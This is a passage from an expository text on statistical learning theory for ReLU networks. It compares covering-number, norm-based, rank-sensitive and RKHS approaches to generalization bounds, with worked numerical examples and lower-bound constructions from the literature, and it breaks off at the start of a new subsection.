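The VC dimension k of a class is the largest number of points that the class can label in all 2^k ways. It is 2 for intervals on a line and d + 1 for half-spaces in d dimensions. Since the VC dimension limits the number of distinct labelings of the training inputs, it bounds the size of a data cover with no approximation error. Petersen and Zech state that the uniform deviation is at most √(2k ln(en/k)/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n). For ReLU networks with P weights of any magnitude, they give an upper limit on k of order PD ln P + PD². Conversely, they state that for every learning algorithm there is a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64, the learned classifier's risk exceeds the best in the class by more than √(k/320n). A guarantee that holds for all distributions therefore needs a VC dimension well below the number of examples.

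The pseudo-dimension extends this idea to functions with real outputs. It is the largest k for which there are k inputs, each with its own threshold, such that functions in the class can lie above or below the thresholds in all 2^k combinations. For a vector space of functions it equals the ordinary dimension. For a network we can treat the threshold as one more input, so upper limits on the VC dimension carry over with little change. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, a pseudo-dimension of k implies a data entropy of order k ln(1/ε). Multiplying every function in a class by 0.001 makes the functions nearly identical but leaves the pseudo-dimension unchanged. Covering numbers do fall when the functions are scaled down, which is why limiting the size of the weights can reduce them.

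### The first way: a grid on the weights

The most direct way to cover a network class is to round every weight to a grid. We then need to bound how much rounding can change the output. Suppose that, in absolute value, every weight is at most b ≥ 1 and every input coordinate is at most 1, and that every layer, including the input, has width at most m. Each entry of a layer's output is a sum of at most m products, so a layer can multiply the largest absolute entry by at most mb, and after i layers no entry exceeds (mb)^i in absolute value.

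Now change the weights of layer i by at most η each. Its inputs are at most (mb)^(i−1), so its outputs change by at most mη(mb)^(i−1). The D − i layers above can multiply this change by at most mb each, and ReLU never increases a difference. At the top the change is at most

mη · (mb)^(i−1) · (mb)^(D−i) = η m^D b^(D−1),

which is the same for every layer. Changing the layers one after another adds up D such terms, so the output moves by at most ηDm^D b^(D−1).

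To keep this below ε, we choose η = ε/(Dm^D b^(D−1)). Each weight then needs ⌈b/η⌉ grid values. For a network with P weights, and leaving out the rounding up,

ln N(F, ε) ≤ P · ( ln D + D ln(mb) + ln(1/ε) ).

Since P is at most m²D, the entropy for a fixed network is of order m²D·ln(1/ε) as ε goes to zero. At practical scales, though, D ln(mb) is by far the largest term in the brackets, so the entropy is closer to m²D² ln(mb).

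A network with 1,000 inputs, depth 10, width 1,000 and a single output has 9,001,000 weights. With b = 1, ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the terms in brackets add up to 2.3 + 69.1 + 4.6 = 76, so the entropy is about 684 million. With n = 50,000, the bound on the gap is √(684,000,000/100,000) ≈ 83, which is worse than the 45 from the discretization trick with 32-bit weights. The grid has to be so fine, at about 110 bits per weight, because the limits on the weights allow outputs of up to 1,000^10 = 10^30.

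Stronger limits on the weights permit a coarser grid. If every matrix has spectral norm at most 1 and inputs have length at most 1, the next layer no longer magnifies an error in the previous one. Rounding each weight to within about ε/(Dm) is then enough.

| Cover of the same network | Entropy per weight | Bound on the gap, n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight at most 1 | 76 | 83 |
| All 32-bit weight settings | 22 | 45 |
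| Each spectral norm at most 1 | 14 | 35 |
| Two values per weight | 0.69 | 7.9 |

The last row is hypothetical, because two values per weight would not give a good approximation, but it shows that the bound stays vacuous however coarse the grid. The bound would fall below 1 only if the entropy were under 100,000, or about 0.011 per weight. Chaining doesn't help much either, because the entropy hardly varies with scale. In the first row it is 71 per weight even at ε = 1. For the same architecture with biases, the general theorem of Petersen and Zech gives a bound of about 510, because its constants are looser.

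### Whether a better cover exists

A cleverer cover might need far fewer functions than the grid. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, rule this out for fully connected ReLU networks whose individual weights and biases are at most b. They consider inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1, and prove for ε below ½ that

c · m²D log( (m+1)^D b^D / ε ) ≤ log N(F, ε) ≤ C · m²D log( (m+1)^D b^D / ε ),

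where c and C are constants that do not depend on the network. The upper bound comes from a weight grid and holds with C = 30. The lower bound requires a width and depth of at least 60. It holds for the sup norm and also for weaker distances such as the average absolute difference over the cube.

The proof of the lower bound constructs many networks that are far apart. Two functions more than 2ε apart cannot lie within ε of the same centre, so covering a set of such functions takes at least as many centres as there are functions. Ou and Bölcskei use zigzag functions of a single input coordinate. About half the layers produce a zigzag whose number of corners is proportional to m²D, with heights that can vary independently. The remaining layers magnify the zigzag by a factor that grows exponentially with depth. After magnification, even tiny differences in height exceed 2ε, which produces the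 extra factor of D in the entropy.

So the grid is optimal up to a constant for this class, and the depth inside the logarithm cannot be removed. These results do not carry over to smaller classes. For instance, a limit of 1 on every spectral norm excludes the magnifying layers, and the third row of the table shows how much the entropy then falls. The lower bound also applies to distance over the whole cube, whereas a data cover only has to match the functions at n points.

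Tight entropy bounds are more useful when a statistician can choose the network's size to suit the sample. Adding weights reduces the approximation error (the distance from the best network to the true function) but increases the entropy. Ou and Bölcskei used their bounds to remove a factor of log⁶(n) from the best known error rate for estimating Lipschitz functions with deep networks, which makes the rate optimal. In such problems the network has far fewer weights than there are examples.

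### The second way: covering each layer's outputs

Bartlett and colleagues cover the vectors that each layer produces on the training data. Two very different weight matrices can then share a centre if they act on the data in nearly the same way. The number of centres depends on the norms of the matrices, and the width enters only through a logarithm.

Their main tool is Maurey's sparsification lemma. Suppose that a vector U is a sum α_1V_1 + … + α_N V_N, where the vectors V_j have length at most 1 and the coefficients are nonnegative and add up to β. Draw k of the vectors at random, choosing V_j with probability α_j/β each time, and multiply their average by β. The result has mean U, and its expected squared distance from U is at most β²/k. At least one outcome of the draw must be as good as the average, so some choice of k vectors gives an error of at most β/√k. There are at most N^k possible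 choices. To reach accuracy ε we need k = ⌈β²/ε²⌉, and the entropy is at most

⌈β²/ε²⌉ · ln N.

The number of building blocks N appears only inside the logarithm, so increasing it has little effect. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people answer it and hardly at all on the size of the country.

To apply the lemma to a layer, we write the layer's inputs as a table X with one row per training example and one column per input neuron. Each weight scales one column of X and adds the result to one column of the output. Each building block is therefore a column of X, rescaled to length 1, given either sign and placed in one of the output columns. A layer with m inputs and m outputs has 2m² building blocks.

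The sum of the coefficients depends on the (2,1)-norm of the weight matrix. Here this means the sum, over all neurons in the layer, of the Euclidean length of the neuron's incoming weights. If this norm is at most a and the layer's inputs have root-mean-square length at most r, the layer has a data cover with entropy at most

⌈a²r²/ε²⌉ · ln(2m²).

For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with a = 10, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 145,000. A weight grid of the same accuracy, for weights up to 1, has an entropy of about 9.2 million. But the norm-based cover can also be larger. The identity matrix has a (2,1)-norm of 1,000, and setting a = 1,000 raises the entropy to 1.45 billion.

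### Composing the layers

Bartlett and colleagues cover the whole network layer by layer, starting with the outputs of layer 1 on the data. They apply the activation to each centre of this cover, use the result as input to layer 2, and construct a new cover of that layer's outputs. They repeat this up to the last layer. The sizes of the covers multiply, so their entropies add.

Let X_i be the true input to layer i on the data, and X̂_i its approximation from the layers below. The next approximation uses a matrix Ŵ_i from the cover, chosen so that Ŵ_i X̂_i lies within ε_i of W_i X̂_i. The error after layer i is then at most

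‖W_i X_i − W_i X̂_i‖ + ‖W_i X̂_i − Ŵ_i X̂_i‖ ≤ s_i ‖X_i − X̂_i‖ + ε_i,

where s_i is the limit on the spectral norm of W_i. The old error grows by a factor of at most s_i, and the layer adds ε_i of its own. At the top of the network, the error ε_i has grown by the product of the spectral norms above layer i. Meanwhile the inputs to layer i may have grown by the product of those below it. Together these two products include every spectral norm except s_i.

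We still have to divide the total error ε among the layers. If layer i receives a share α_i of it, its entropy is proportional to (a_i/s_i)²/α_i², where a_i is the limit on its (2,1)-norm. The total is smallest when α_i is proportional to (a_i/s_i)^(2/3). For inputs of length at most 1, the entropy of the whole network is then at most about

(ln(2m²)/ε²) · R², where R = (s_1 s_2 ⋯ s_D) · ( (a_1/s_1)^(2/3) + … + (a_D/s_D)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

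Bartlett and colleagues call R the spectral complexity. The entropy grows like 1/ε², which is the case where chaining helps most. They apply Dudley's bound to a margin loss, where the margin of an example is the output for the correct class minus the largest other output. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every γ > 0 satisfy

error rate ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( R ln m / (γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ),

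where Õ leaves out constants and further logarithmic factors. Here R comes from the actual norms of the trained network, so nobody has to fix limits in advance. The proof achieves this with a union bound over many possible sets of limits.

The bound does not depend explicitly on the number of classes. Bartlett and colleagues note that earlier analyses, which bounded the Rademacher complexity of each output separately, had an extra factor of the square root of the number of classes. The theorem also allows a fixed reference matrix M_i for each layer, and a_i then measures the difference W_i − M_i. The reference matrix can be zero, the identity or the initial weights, but it must not depend on the training data.

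### The correction in an example

Consider again the network of nine 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrices followed by a row of norm 1, for which the Frobenius norms gave a bound of about 670 billion. Its spectral norms are all 1, and the ratio a_i/s_i is 1,000 for each identity matrix and 1 for the final row. Hence

R = (9 · 1,000^(2/3) + 1)^(3/2) = 901^(3/2) ≈ 27,000.

With n = 50,000, R/√n is about 121, which is far below 670 billion but still vacuous, even before including the constants and logarithms. For fixed norm limits, the theorem multiplies R/(γ√n) by 72 ln(2m) ln(n), which is about 5,900 here.

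If the reference matrices are identities, the first nine terms are zero and R = 1. The network class then contains only small departures from the nine identity layers, and R/√n is 0.0045. For a margin of 1, the factor of 5,900 still raises the bound to 26, and bringing the bound below 1 takes about 100 million examples.

The (2,1)-norm depends on how the weights are distributed among the neurons as well as on their total size. It lies between the Frobenius norm and √m times the Frobenius norm. For a rank-1 matrix of Frobenius norm 1, it is 1 if a single neuron has all the weight and about 32 if 1,000 neurons share it equally. The bound is therefore smaller for layers in which few neurons have large incoming weights, or in which few have moved away from the reference.

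Another proof, which adds random noise to the weights, gives a bound with the same product of spectral norms but a different correction. It replaces the sum in R with D√m times the square root of the sum of the squared ratios of Frobenius to spectral norm. For the identity network with zero reference matrices, this gives about 30,000, close to the 27,000 above. Bartlett and colleagues show that, apart from logarithmic factors, this bound is never smaller than theirs. They also compared their bound with the test errors of trained networks.

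### Between counting weights and measuring norms

A weight grid works well for matrices with few free parameters, and a norm-based cover for matrices with small entries. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* combines the two covers by using singular values to split each matrix into two parts. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches a certain set of perpendicular directions. The largest is the spectral norm, the number of nonzero ones is the rank, and the square root of the sum of their squares is the Frobenius norm.

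For 0 < p ≤ 2, let M^p be the sum of the p-th powers of the singular values. Then M is the Schatten p quasi-norm, which is the Frobenius norm when p = 2. As p approaches 0, the p-th power of each nonzero singular value approaches 1, so M^p approaches the rank.

Now choose a threshold τ. At most M^p/τ^p singular values can exceed it, because otherwise their p-th powers would add up to more than M^p. The part of an m × m matrix with the singular values above τ therefore has low rank. About 2m numbers per unit of rank describe it, and a grid on those numbers covers it with an entropy of order m(M/τ)^p. The remaining part has at most m singular values, none above τ, so its squared Frobenius norm is at most mτ². For inputs of length at most 1, a norm-based cover has an entropy of order mτ²/ε². Raising τ shrinks the first entropy and increases the second. They balance at τ = M^(p/(p+2)) ε^(2/(p+2)),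 where both are of order

m · (M/ε)^(2p/(p+2)),

apart from logarithmic factors. When p approaches 0 this becomes m times the rank, as in a count of parameters, and at p = 2 it is mM/ε.

For whole networks of rank r, the bound at p = 0 requires on the order of mrD² examples, while a bound based only on the number of weights requires m²D². One of the two factors of D comes from the logarithm of how much errors can grow through the layers, as it did for the weight grid. The product of spectral norms does not appear in the bound at p = 0, and only its square root appears at p = 2. The theorem holds for all values of p at once, so one can choose p separately for each layer after training.

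The table compares the methods for m = 1,000 and D = 10, when every matrix has r singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. It leaves out constants and logarithms, and for the two norm-based bounds it assumes a margin of 1 and the largest possible (2,1)-norm.

| Method | Order of examples needed | r = 10 | r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norms, √D version | D · r^D | 100 billion | 10^31 |
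| Spectral norms with (2,1) correction | D³mr | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Counting weights | D²m² | 100 million | 100 million |
| Rank-sensitive cover, p = 0 | D²mr | 1 million | 100 million |

The rank-sensitive cover requires the fewest examples at low rank, but that number, a million, is still 20 times the size of CIFAR-10. Its advantage depends on trained matrices having low rank, at least approximately, which some theory supports. In a network of depth D without activations, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces a given overall matrix is D times the sum of that matrix's singular values, each raised to the power 2/D. At depth 10 the power is 0.2, so a singular value of 10 contributes 1.6 and one of 0.001 contributes 0.25. A penalty on squared weights therefore acts much like a penalty on the rank. Theorists have proved related results for networks with activations, but only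 under specific conditions.

The method does not fully include the norm-based bound as a special case, because even at p = 2 it depends explicitly on the width, a dependence that *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* describes as a slight bias towards counting parameters. Another refinement in the same work reduces the product of spectral norms for p above 0. In the term for layer i, it replaces the product of the norms below that layer with the greatest length of the layer's inputs on the training data, or with 1, whichever is larger. These lengths are usually much smaller than the product allows, but the spectral norms of layer i and every layer above it remain in the bound.

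## Which parts of the difficulty cannot be removed

The upper bounds so far grow with the product of the layers' norms, and some also grow with the width or the depth. Such a factor can appear because the class is that large or because the proof is loose. We can distinguish these cases with lower bounds, which come from finding networks in the class that fit random signs well. Below, K is the product of the norm limits of all the layers, so K = Λ^D if each of the D layers has the limit Λ.

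### The product of norms

A network with one neuron per layer is enough to show that K cannot disappear. Fix a vector u of length 1. Let the first layer compute ReLU(Λu·x), let each later layer multiply by Λ, and let the final weight be Λ or −Λ. If all n training inputs equal u, the network outputs K on all of them or −K on all of them. Choosing the sign that agrees with the majority of the random signs gives

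R̂(F) ≥ K · E|s_1 + … + s_n| / n ≈ 0.8K/√n.

Golowich and colleagues use essentially this construction. Every matrix in it has rank 1, so its spectral and Frobenius norms are equal, and the result holds whichever norm we bound. For D = 10, Λ = 2 and n = 50,000, the lower bound is 3.7, and the √D theorem for Frobenius norms gives an upper bound of 22. A better proof could therefore lower the worst-case bound by at most a factor of six for these values.

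The dependence on the product does not require an unusual data set such as identical inputs. For spectral norms, Bartlett and colleagues prove a lower bound that holds for any inputs, by reducing the problem to linear functions. A ReLU network can compute a linear function using the identity ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. Two neurons compute ReLU(w·x) and ReLU(−w·x), further layers multiply both values by Λ, and the last layer subtracts one from the other. If each layer has spectral norm at most Λ, the class contains every linear function whose weight vector has length at most K/2. The Rademacher complexity of the class is therefore at least 0.35K/√n for any inputs of length 1.

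Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, use the same pair of neurons when the limit applies to the sum of absolute weights into each neuron. If input coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and one coordinate always equals 1 or −1, their lower bound is again 0.35K/√n and their upper bound is K√(2(D + ln d)/n). For depth D = 10 and d = 1,000 input coordinates, the upper bound is about 16 times the lower bound.

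### Large outputs and hard learning problems

In these examples K appears because the outputs can be about as large as K. Large outputs alone do not make learning hard. A class containing only the constant functions 1,000 and −1,000 has a Rademacher complexity of about 800/√n. But if the loss lies between 0 and 1, the finite-class theorem applies with N = 2, and the gap is small after a few hundred examples. A lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of a network's outputs therefore does not prove that learning with a bounded loss needs many examples.

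*The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2022) therefore uses a stricter measure, the fat-shattering dimension. A class shatters k inputs with margin ε if there is a threshold θ such that, for each of the 2^k ways to label the inputs "high" or "low", some function in the class is at least θ + ε on every high input and at most θ − ε on every low one. The fat-shattering dimension at scale ε is the largest such k. By a standard theorem, it is a lower bound, up to constants, on the number of examples needed to learn to accuracy ε on every distribution.

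Shattering implies a large Rademacher complexity. If the training set consists of the k shattered inputs, then for each sign pattern F contains a function that is high where the sign is +1 and low where it is −1. This function's average signed output is at least ε plus θ times the average sign. The average sign has mean zero, so R̂(F) ≥ ε.

The converse fails. The two constant functions above can shatter one input with a margin of 1,000, but they cannot shatter two inputs with any margin. Linear functions with weight vectors of length at most K show the same difference. On inputs of length 1 with d coordinates, it can take about (K/ε)² examples to bring their Rademacher complexity below ε, but their fat-shattering dimension is only of order min(d, (K/ε)²). If d = 10 and K/ε = 1,000, the fat-shattering dimension is about ten, while the number of examples needed can be about a million.

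### Why spectral norms leave a dependence on width

An m × m matrix of spectral norm 1 can have all m singular values equal to 1, whereas the squared singular values of a matrix of Frobenius norm 1 must sum to 1. Golowich and colleagues use this difference to prove a lower bound.

Let the training set contain each of the m coordinate vectors n/m times. The first weight matrix is diagonal, with entries Λ or −Λ, so its spectral norm is Λ. The activation returns the largest entry of the result. On the j-th coordinate vector, the output is Λ if the j-th diagonal entry is positive, and 0 otherwise. We can therefore choose Λ or 0 separately for each of the m groups of identical inputs, depending on whether the random signs in that group add up to a positive number. The sum for one group is typically of size √(n/m), and the m groups together contribute about √(mn). Later layers multiply the outputs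 by their own norms, which gives

R̂(F) ≥ c · K√(m/n)

for a constant c. Under a Frobenius limit, the diagonal entries could only be Λ/√m, and the factor √m would cancel. For Schatten norms with p above 2, a factor of m^(1/2 − 1/p) remains. For width 1,000 this is 5.6 at p = 4 and 32 for the spectral norm.

A weakness of the construction is that activations used in practice usually act on each entry separately. *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018) proves a lower bound with the factor √m for ordinary ReLU networks, though this is still a bound on Rademacher complexity. Linear networks with the same spectral norms do not have the √m factor, so the ReLU itself must cause it.

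Vardi and colleagues prove that the fat-shattering dimension also grows with the width. They consider networks with one hidden layer, f(x) = u·ReLU(Wx), where the length of u and the spectral norm of W are each at most Λ, so K = Λ². If the input dimension is large enough, the class can shatter

c · K²m/ε²

inputs of length at most 1 with margin ε, provided that this number exceeds a constant times 1 + Λ² + m. Without the activation, the network would be a linear function and the number would be about K²/ε² at any width.

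Given k perpendicular inputs of length 1, with k at least m, and an arbitrary labelling of them, the proof sets the weights as follows.

1. Draw a random sign for each pair of a neuron and an input. Choose W so that on a high input each neuron receives δ or −δ, according to its sign, and on a low input every neuron receives 0.
2. Give every neuron the same output weight, Λ/√m. On a low input the network outputs 0. On a high input about half of the neurons receive δ, and ReLU replaces the −δ in the other half with zero. The output is therefore about (Λ/√m) · (m/2) · δ = Λ√m·δ/2.
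3. Make δ as large as the limit on W allows. A random m × k matrix of signs has a spectral norm of only about √m + √k, which is at most 2√k, so δ can be Λ/(2√k).

The output on high inputs is then about K√(m/k)/4, which stays above 2ε as long as k is at most K²m/(64ε²). For K = 1, ε = 0.05 and m = 1,000, this limit is about 6,000 inputs, while linear functions of the same norm can shatter only 400.

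The second step is the important one. Without ReLU, the neurons that receive δ and those that receive −δ would nearly cancel. The same effect appears in a single matrix. An m × m matrix whose entries are randomly 1/√m or −1/√m has a spectral norm of about 2 at any width. Taking the absolute value of every entry makes them all 1/√m and raises the spectral norm to √m.

Limiting the Frobenius norm of W is enough to make the number of examples needed independent of the width. Vardi and colleagues show that about K²/ε² examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors, where K is now the limit on the length of u times the limit on the Frobenius norm of W. Their theorem covers every Lipschitz activation with σ(0) = 0, whereas the earlier peeling argument covers only ReLU and its variants.

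### Cases where spectral norms are enough

The lower bound depends on the kink in ReLU at zero. A smooth activation is almost linear near zero, so the positive and negative halves nearly cancel as k grows and δ shrinks. Suppose σ(t) = a_1t + a_2t² + …, and let σ̃ be the same series with each coefficient replaced by its absolute value. Vardi and colleagues prove that (Λσ̃(Λ)/ε)² examples are enough for inputs of length at most 1, whatever the width.

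This number can still be very large. One example is a smooth version of ReLU that approaches ReLU as a sharpness parameter r increases. Its σ̃(1) is 0.84 at r = 1 and about 54 at r = 3, which multiplies the number of examples by about 4,000. σ̃(1) grows without limit as r increases, which it must if the lower bound for ReLU is correct.

Convolutional layers are another exception. They apply one small set of weights, called a filter, to many patches of the input, so their weight matrix cannot hold an independent random sign for every neuron and input. With a linear output layer, 2qK²/ε² examples suffice for ReLU, where q is the largest number of patches that share an input coordinate. For a 3 × 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time over a single-channel image, q is 9. If the network instead outputs the maximum over all patches, the required number of examples grows like ln m, and a matching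 lower bound shows that this logarithm is unavoidable.

The input dimension d also matters, because the lower bound for general ReLU networks needs many input coordinates. When d is fixed, a crude argument using only spectral norms removes the bound's dependence on both width and depth. Every network in the class is K-Lipschitz, and Golowich and colleagues note that the class of all K-Lipschitz functions gives a complexity of order K/n^(1/d), where n is the number of examples. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, halving this bound requires 2^3072 times as many examples.

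Even under a Frobenius limit, the effect of the input dimension d is unclear. For one hidden layer and fixed d, Vardi and colleagues show that the class can shatter on the order of min(md, K√d/ε) inputs, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 3,072, K/ε = 1,000 and a sufficiently wide layer, this lower bound is about 55,000 inputs, while the upper bound is about a million. They leave open which bound is closer to the true value.

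For deeper networks, *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a bound that does not depend on the width and needs a Frobenius limit only on the first layer, with spectral limits on the rest. The bound builds on a result for linear functions with many outputs, where the number of examples required is exponential in the square of the ratio of the norm limit to ε. If that ratio is 10, the number is around 2^100, or 10^30, before logarithmic corrections to the exponent. The lower bound for these linear functions is also exponential.

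### When depth adds nothing

Depth is different, because some very deep classes are no larger than shallow ones. Return to the chain with one neuron per layer, now with any weights whose sizes multiply to at most K:

f(x) = ReLU(w_D · ReLU( … w_2 · ReLU(w_1·x) … )).

Here w_1 is a vector and the other weights are single numbers. For c ≥ 0, ReLU(c·ReLU(t)) = c·ReLU(t), so positive weights multiply together. If any later weight is negative, the output is always zero. The chain therefore computes ReLU(w·x) for some w of length at most K, and a chain of any depth can compute every such function, so the class is the same at every depth. By contraction, its Rademacher complexity is at most K/√n.

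The general bounds do not reflect this. The table gives the complexity of the chain for K = 1, in multiples of 1/√n. The last column leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Depth | True value, at most | Frobenius norms, √D version | Spectral norms with (2,1) correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4.7 | 32 |
| 100 | 1 | 12.8 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 38 | 32,000 |

The correction term of Bartlett and colleagues is always at least D^(3/2), even if every layer has rank 1. Golowich and colleagues argue that a satisfactory analysis should give a depth-independent bound for this class.

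### Replacing a deep network by a shallow one

Golowich and colleagues obtain such a bound by showing that a deep network with limited norms must be close to a shallow network followed by a function of one variable. Let K be the product of the limits on the layers' Frobenius norms, and suppose that the product of the layers' spectral norms is at least Γ for every network in the class. The ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm is at least 1 in each layer, and the product of these ratios over all layers is at most K/Γ. At least one of the first r layers therefore has a ratio of at most (K/Γ)^(1/r).

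A ratio near 1 means that one singular value accounts for nearly all of the matrix. With K/Γ = 10 and r = 500, some layer has a ratio of at most 1.005, and its second singular value is less than 10% of its largest. Replacing this matrix with its best rank-1 approximation changes the network's output by less than 10% of the product of the spectral norms.

A rank-1 matrix outputs a single number t times a fixed vector, so the layers above it, however many there are, compute a Lipschitz function of t. On a grid with spacing ε, a rounded 1-Lipschitz function moves up or down one step or stays level at each grid point. The number of rounded functions is therefore at most 3 to the power of the number of grid points. The entropy grows only like 1/ε, so the upper layers add little to the complexity beyond logarithmic factors.

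What remains is a network of depth at most r, whose complexity is of order K√(r/n), and the approximation error from the rank-1 replacement, which is of order K√(ln(K/Γ)/r). A larger r raises the complexity and lowers the error. They balance when r is about √n, and both are then of order

K/n^(1/4),

apart from logarithms of n and K/Γ. The depth D has disappeared, but halving the bound now takes 16 times as many examples, compared with four times for a bound proportional to 1/√n. The same method applied to the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues, with Frobenius limits added, gives a rate of only n^(−1/8), so that halving takes 256 times as many examples.

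At realistic depths, the older √D bound is usually tighter than the depth-free bound. For n = 50,000, the depth-free bound contains a factor of (ln n)^(3/4), or about 6. Ignoring the other constants, it is smaller than the √D bound only for networks with more than about 8,000 layers. The depth-free bound also requires K to stay bounded as the depth grows, which Golowich and colleagues call a restrictive assumption in practice.

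### Keeping the faster rate

Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, found that the slower rate is often unnecessary. He limits both the Frobenius and the spectral norm of each layer. Let ρ_i be the product of the first i spectral limits divided by the product of the first i Frobenius limits, with ρ_0 = 1. For inputs of length at most 1, he proves

R̂(F) ≤ 15K/√n · √(ρ_0 + ρ_1 + … + ρ_(D−1)).

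Golowich and colleagues peel off all the layers at once and control the random fluctuations with the Frobenius norms. Sellke peels them off in blocks, stopping at intermediate layers, where the outputs can be no larger than the product of the spectral norms so far. If that product is much smaller than the product of the Frobenius norms, the fluctuations are smaller, and removing the next block adds less to the bound.

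Suppose that every spectral limit is 1/√2 times the Frobenius limit, which allows two equal singular values in each layer. The sum is then less than 3.42 at any depth, and the bound is at most 27.8K/√n. Because of the constant 15, the bound improves on the √D theorem only beyond about 515 layers, but its rate in n is no slower.

The improvement disappears when the spectral and Frobenius limits are almost equal in nearly all the early layers, because the sum is then close to D and the bound again has a factor of √D. This happens for the single-neuron chain, where a direct argument shows that depth has no effect. It also happens if only the Frobenius norms are limited, since the spectral norms can then be as large as the Frobenius norms. For that class, this upper bound is still larger than the lower bound of 0.8K/√n by a factor of order √D.

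### Different weights, same function

The bounds may also be loose because many weight settings give the same function. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer leaves the function unchanged, although removing these duplicates barely lowered the count of 32-bit networks. With ReLU, we can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights by any c > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the function. Reversing the signs of both sets of weights has the same effect if the activation is odd, such as the hyperbolic tangent.

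Duplicate weight settings that compute the same function do not affect the Rademacher complexity, the fat-shattering dimension or the exact covering number, which depend only on the functions. They matter when we estimate the covering number by counting weight settings, as we do with a weight grid. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (Shen, 2023) removes the duplicates that come from reordering hidden neurons.

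If the m neurons of a single hidden layer all have different biases, there are m! ways to order them. Shen keeps only the settings in which the biases are in descending order. These still produce every function in the class but fill only 1/m! of the space of weights. For ReLU networks with weights and biases between −1 and 1 and inputs of length at most 1, his theorem gives

N(F, ε) ≤ (32√d·m/ε)^P / m!, where P = (d + 2)m + 1 is the number of weights and biases.

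For 128 neurons, the divisor 128! is about 10^215, but its logarithm is only 496. With 784-pixel MNIST images as inputs, the network has 100,609 weights and biases, and at ε = 0.01 its entropy is about 1.64 million before removing duplicates. Removing them lowers the entropy by 0.03%, and with n = 50,000 the bound on the gap stays at about 4.0.

The saving is small because it is about ln m − 1 per neuron, or 3.9 here, while each neuron's 786 weights and biases contribute about 16 each. In deep networks, the factorials of all the hidden layers multiply. For the network of depth 10 and width 1,000, they reduce the grid entropy of 684 million by about 53,000. Shen acknowledges that his bounds still grow with the number of parameters and can be vacuous for very large networks.

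Rescaling does not help much more, because using it to fix the length of each neuron's incoming weights removes only about one adjustable number per neuron. It does give a reason to measure networks by products of norms. Doubling W and halving u leaves the function and the product of their norms unchanged, but changes the sum of their squared weights. Vardi and colleagues point out that the smallest sum of squares rescaling can reach is twice the product of the length of u and the Frobenius norm of W. Minimising the sum of squared weights of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network is therefore equivalent to minimising that product.

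The lower bound of Ou and Bölcskei shows that the weight grid is optimal up to a constant factor for wide and deep enough networks whose only constraint is a bound on each weight. Removing every duplicate created by such symmetries could therefore reduce the entropy estimate by at most that factor.

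## How a network is placed inside an RKHS

The bound Λ/√n for linear functions still holds if we replace each input with a much longer list of features, even an infinite one. An RKHS embedding shows that every network in a class is a linear function of such a list, with a weight vector of norm at most B. We can then bound the complexity of the class without finding its best network.

### Kernels and the functions they define

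A feature map φ turns an input x into a vector φ(x) of features. Its kernel is the inner product K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) for two inputs x and x′. (From here on, K is a kernel and no longer a product of norms.) For inputs with two coordinates, take the feature map

φ(x) = (x_1², x_1x_2, x_2x_1, x_2²).

Multiplying out gives K(x, x′) = (x_1x_1′ + x_2x_2′)² = (x·x′)², so we can compute the kernel without listing the features. For 784-pixel MNIST images, the kernel (x·x′)⁴ has about 378 billion features of this kind, but computing it takes one inner product of two 784-dimensional vectors and two squarings.

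The RKHS of K contains every function of the form f(x) = w·φ(x). The function x_1x_2 belongs to it, with weight vector (0, 1, 0, 0). The vector (0, ½, ½, 0) gives the same function, because the second and third features are equal. The RKHS norm ‖f‖ is the length of the shortest weight vector that gives f, so the norm of x_1x_2 is √(¼ + ¼) ≈ 0.71. The inner product of two functions is the inner product of their shortest weight vectors.

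If we fix x, the kernel K(x, ·) is itself a function in the RKHS, with weight vector φ(x). The reproducing property is the equation

f(x) = ⟨f, K(x, ·)⟩.

For f(x) = x_1x_2 and x = (0.6, 0.8), the features are (0.36, 0.48, 0.48, 0.64), and their inner product with (0, ½, ½, 0) is 0.48 = 0.6 × 0.8. Since an inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ √K(x, x). Functions that are close in norm are therefore close at every input. *Understanding Neural Networks with Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (Bartolucci, De Vito and colleagues, 2021) defines an RKHS by a property of this kind and notes that the definition through feature maps is equivalent.

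### The complexity of a ball

The ball of radius B contains all functions with ‖f‖ ≤ B. The argument for linear functions applies to it with φ(x_i) in place of x_i, and gives

R̂ = (B/n) · E ‖s_1φ(x_1) + … + s_nφ(x_n)‖ ≤ (B/n) · √( K(x_1, x_1) + … + K(x_n, x_n) ).

If K(x, x) is at most 1 for every input, this gives R̂ ≤ B/√n. With B = 10 and n = 50,000, the bound is 0.045.

The length in this formula is easy to compute, unlike the supremum over a network's weights, because its square is the sum of s_i s_j K(x_i, x_j) over all pairs of training examples. The upper bound is also nearly tight, since the Khintchine–Kahane inequality, a standard result on random signs, implies that the average length is at least 1/√2 times the square root on the right. If K(x, x) = 1 on the training data, the complexity of the ball therefore lies between B/√(2n) and B/√n.

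### One neuron as a linear function

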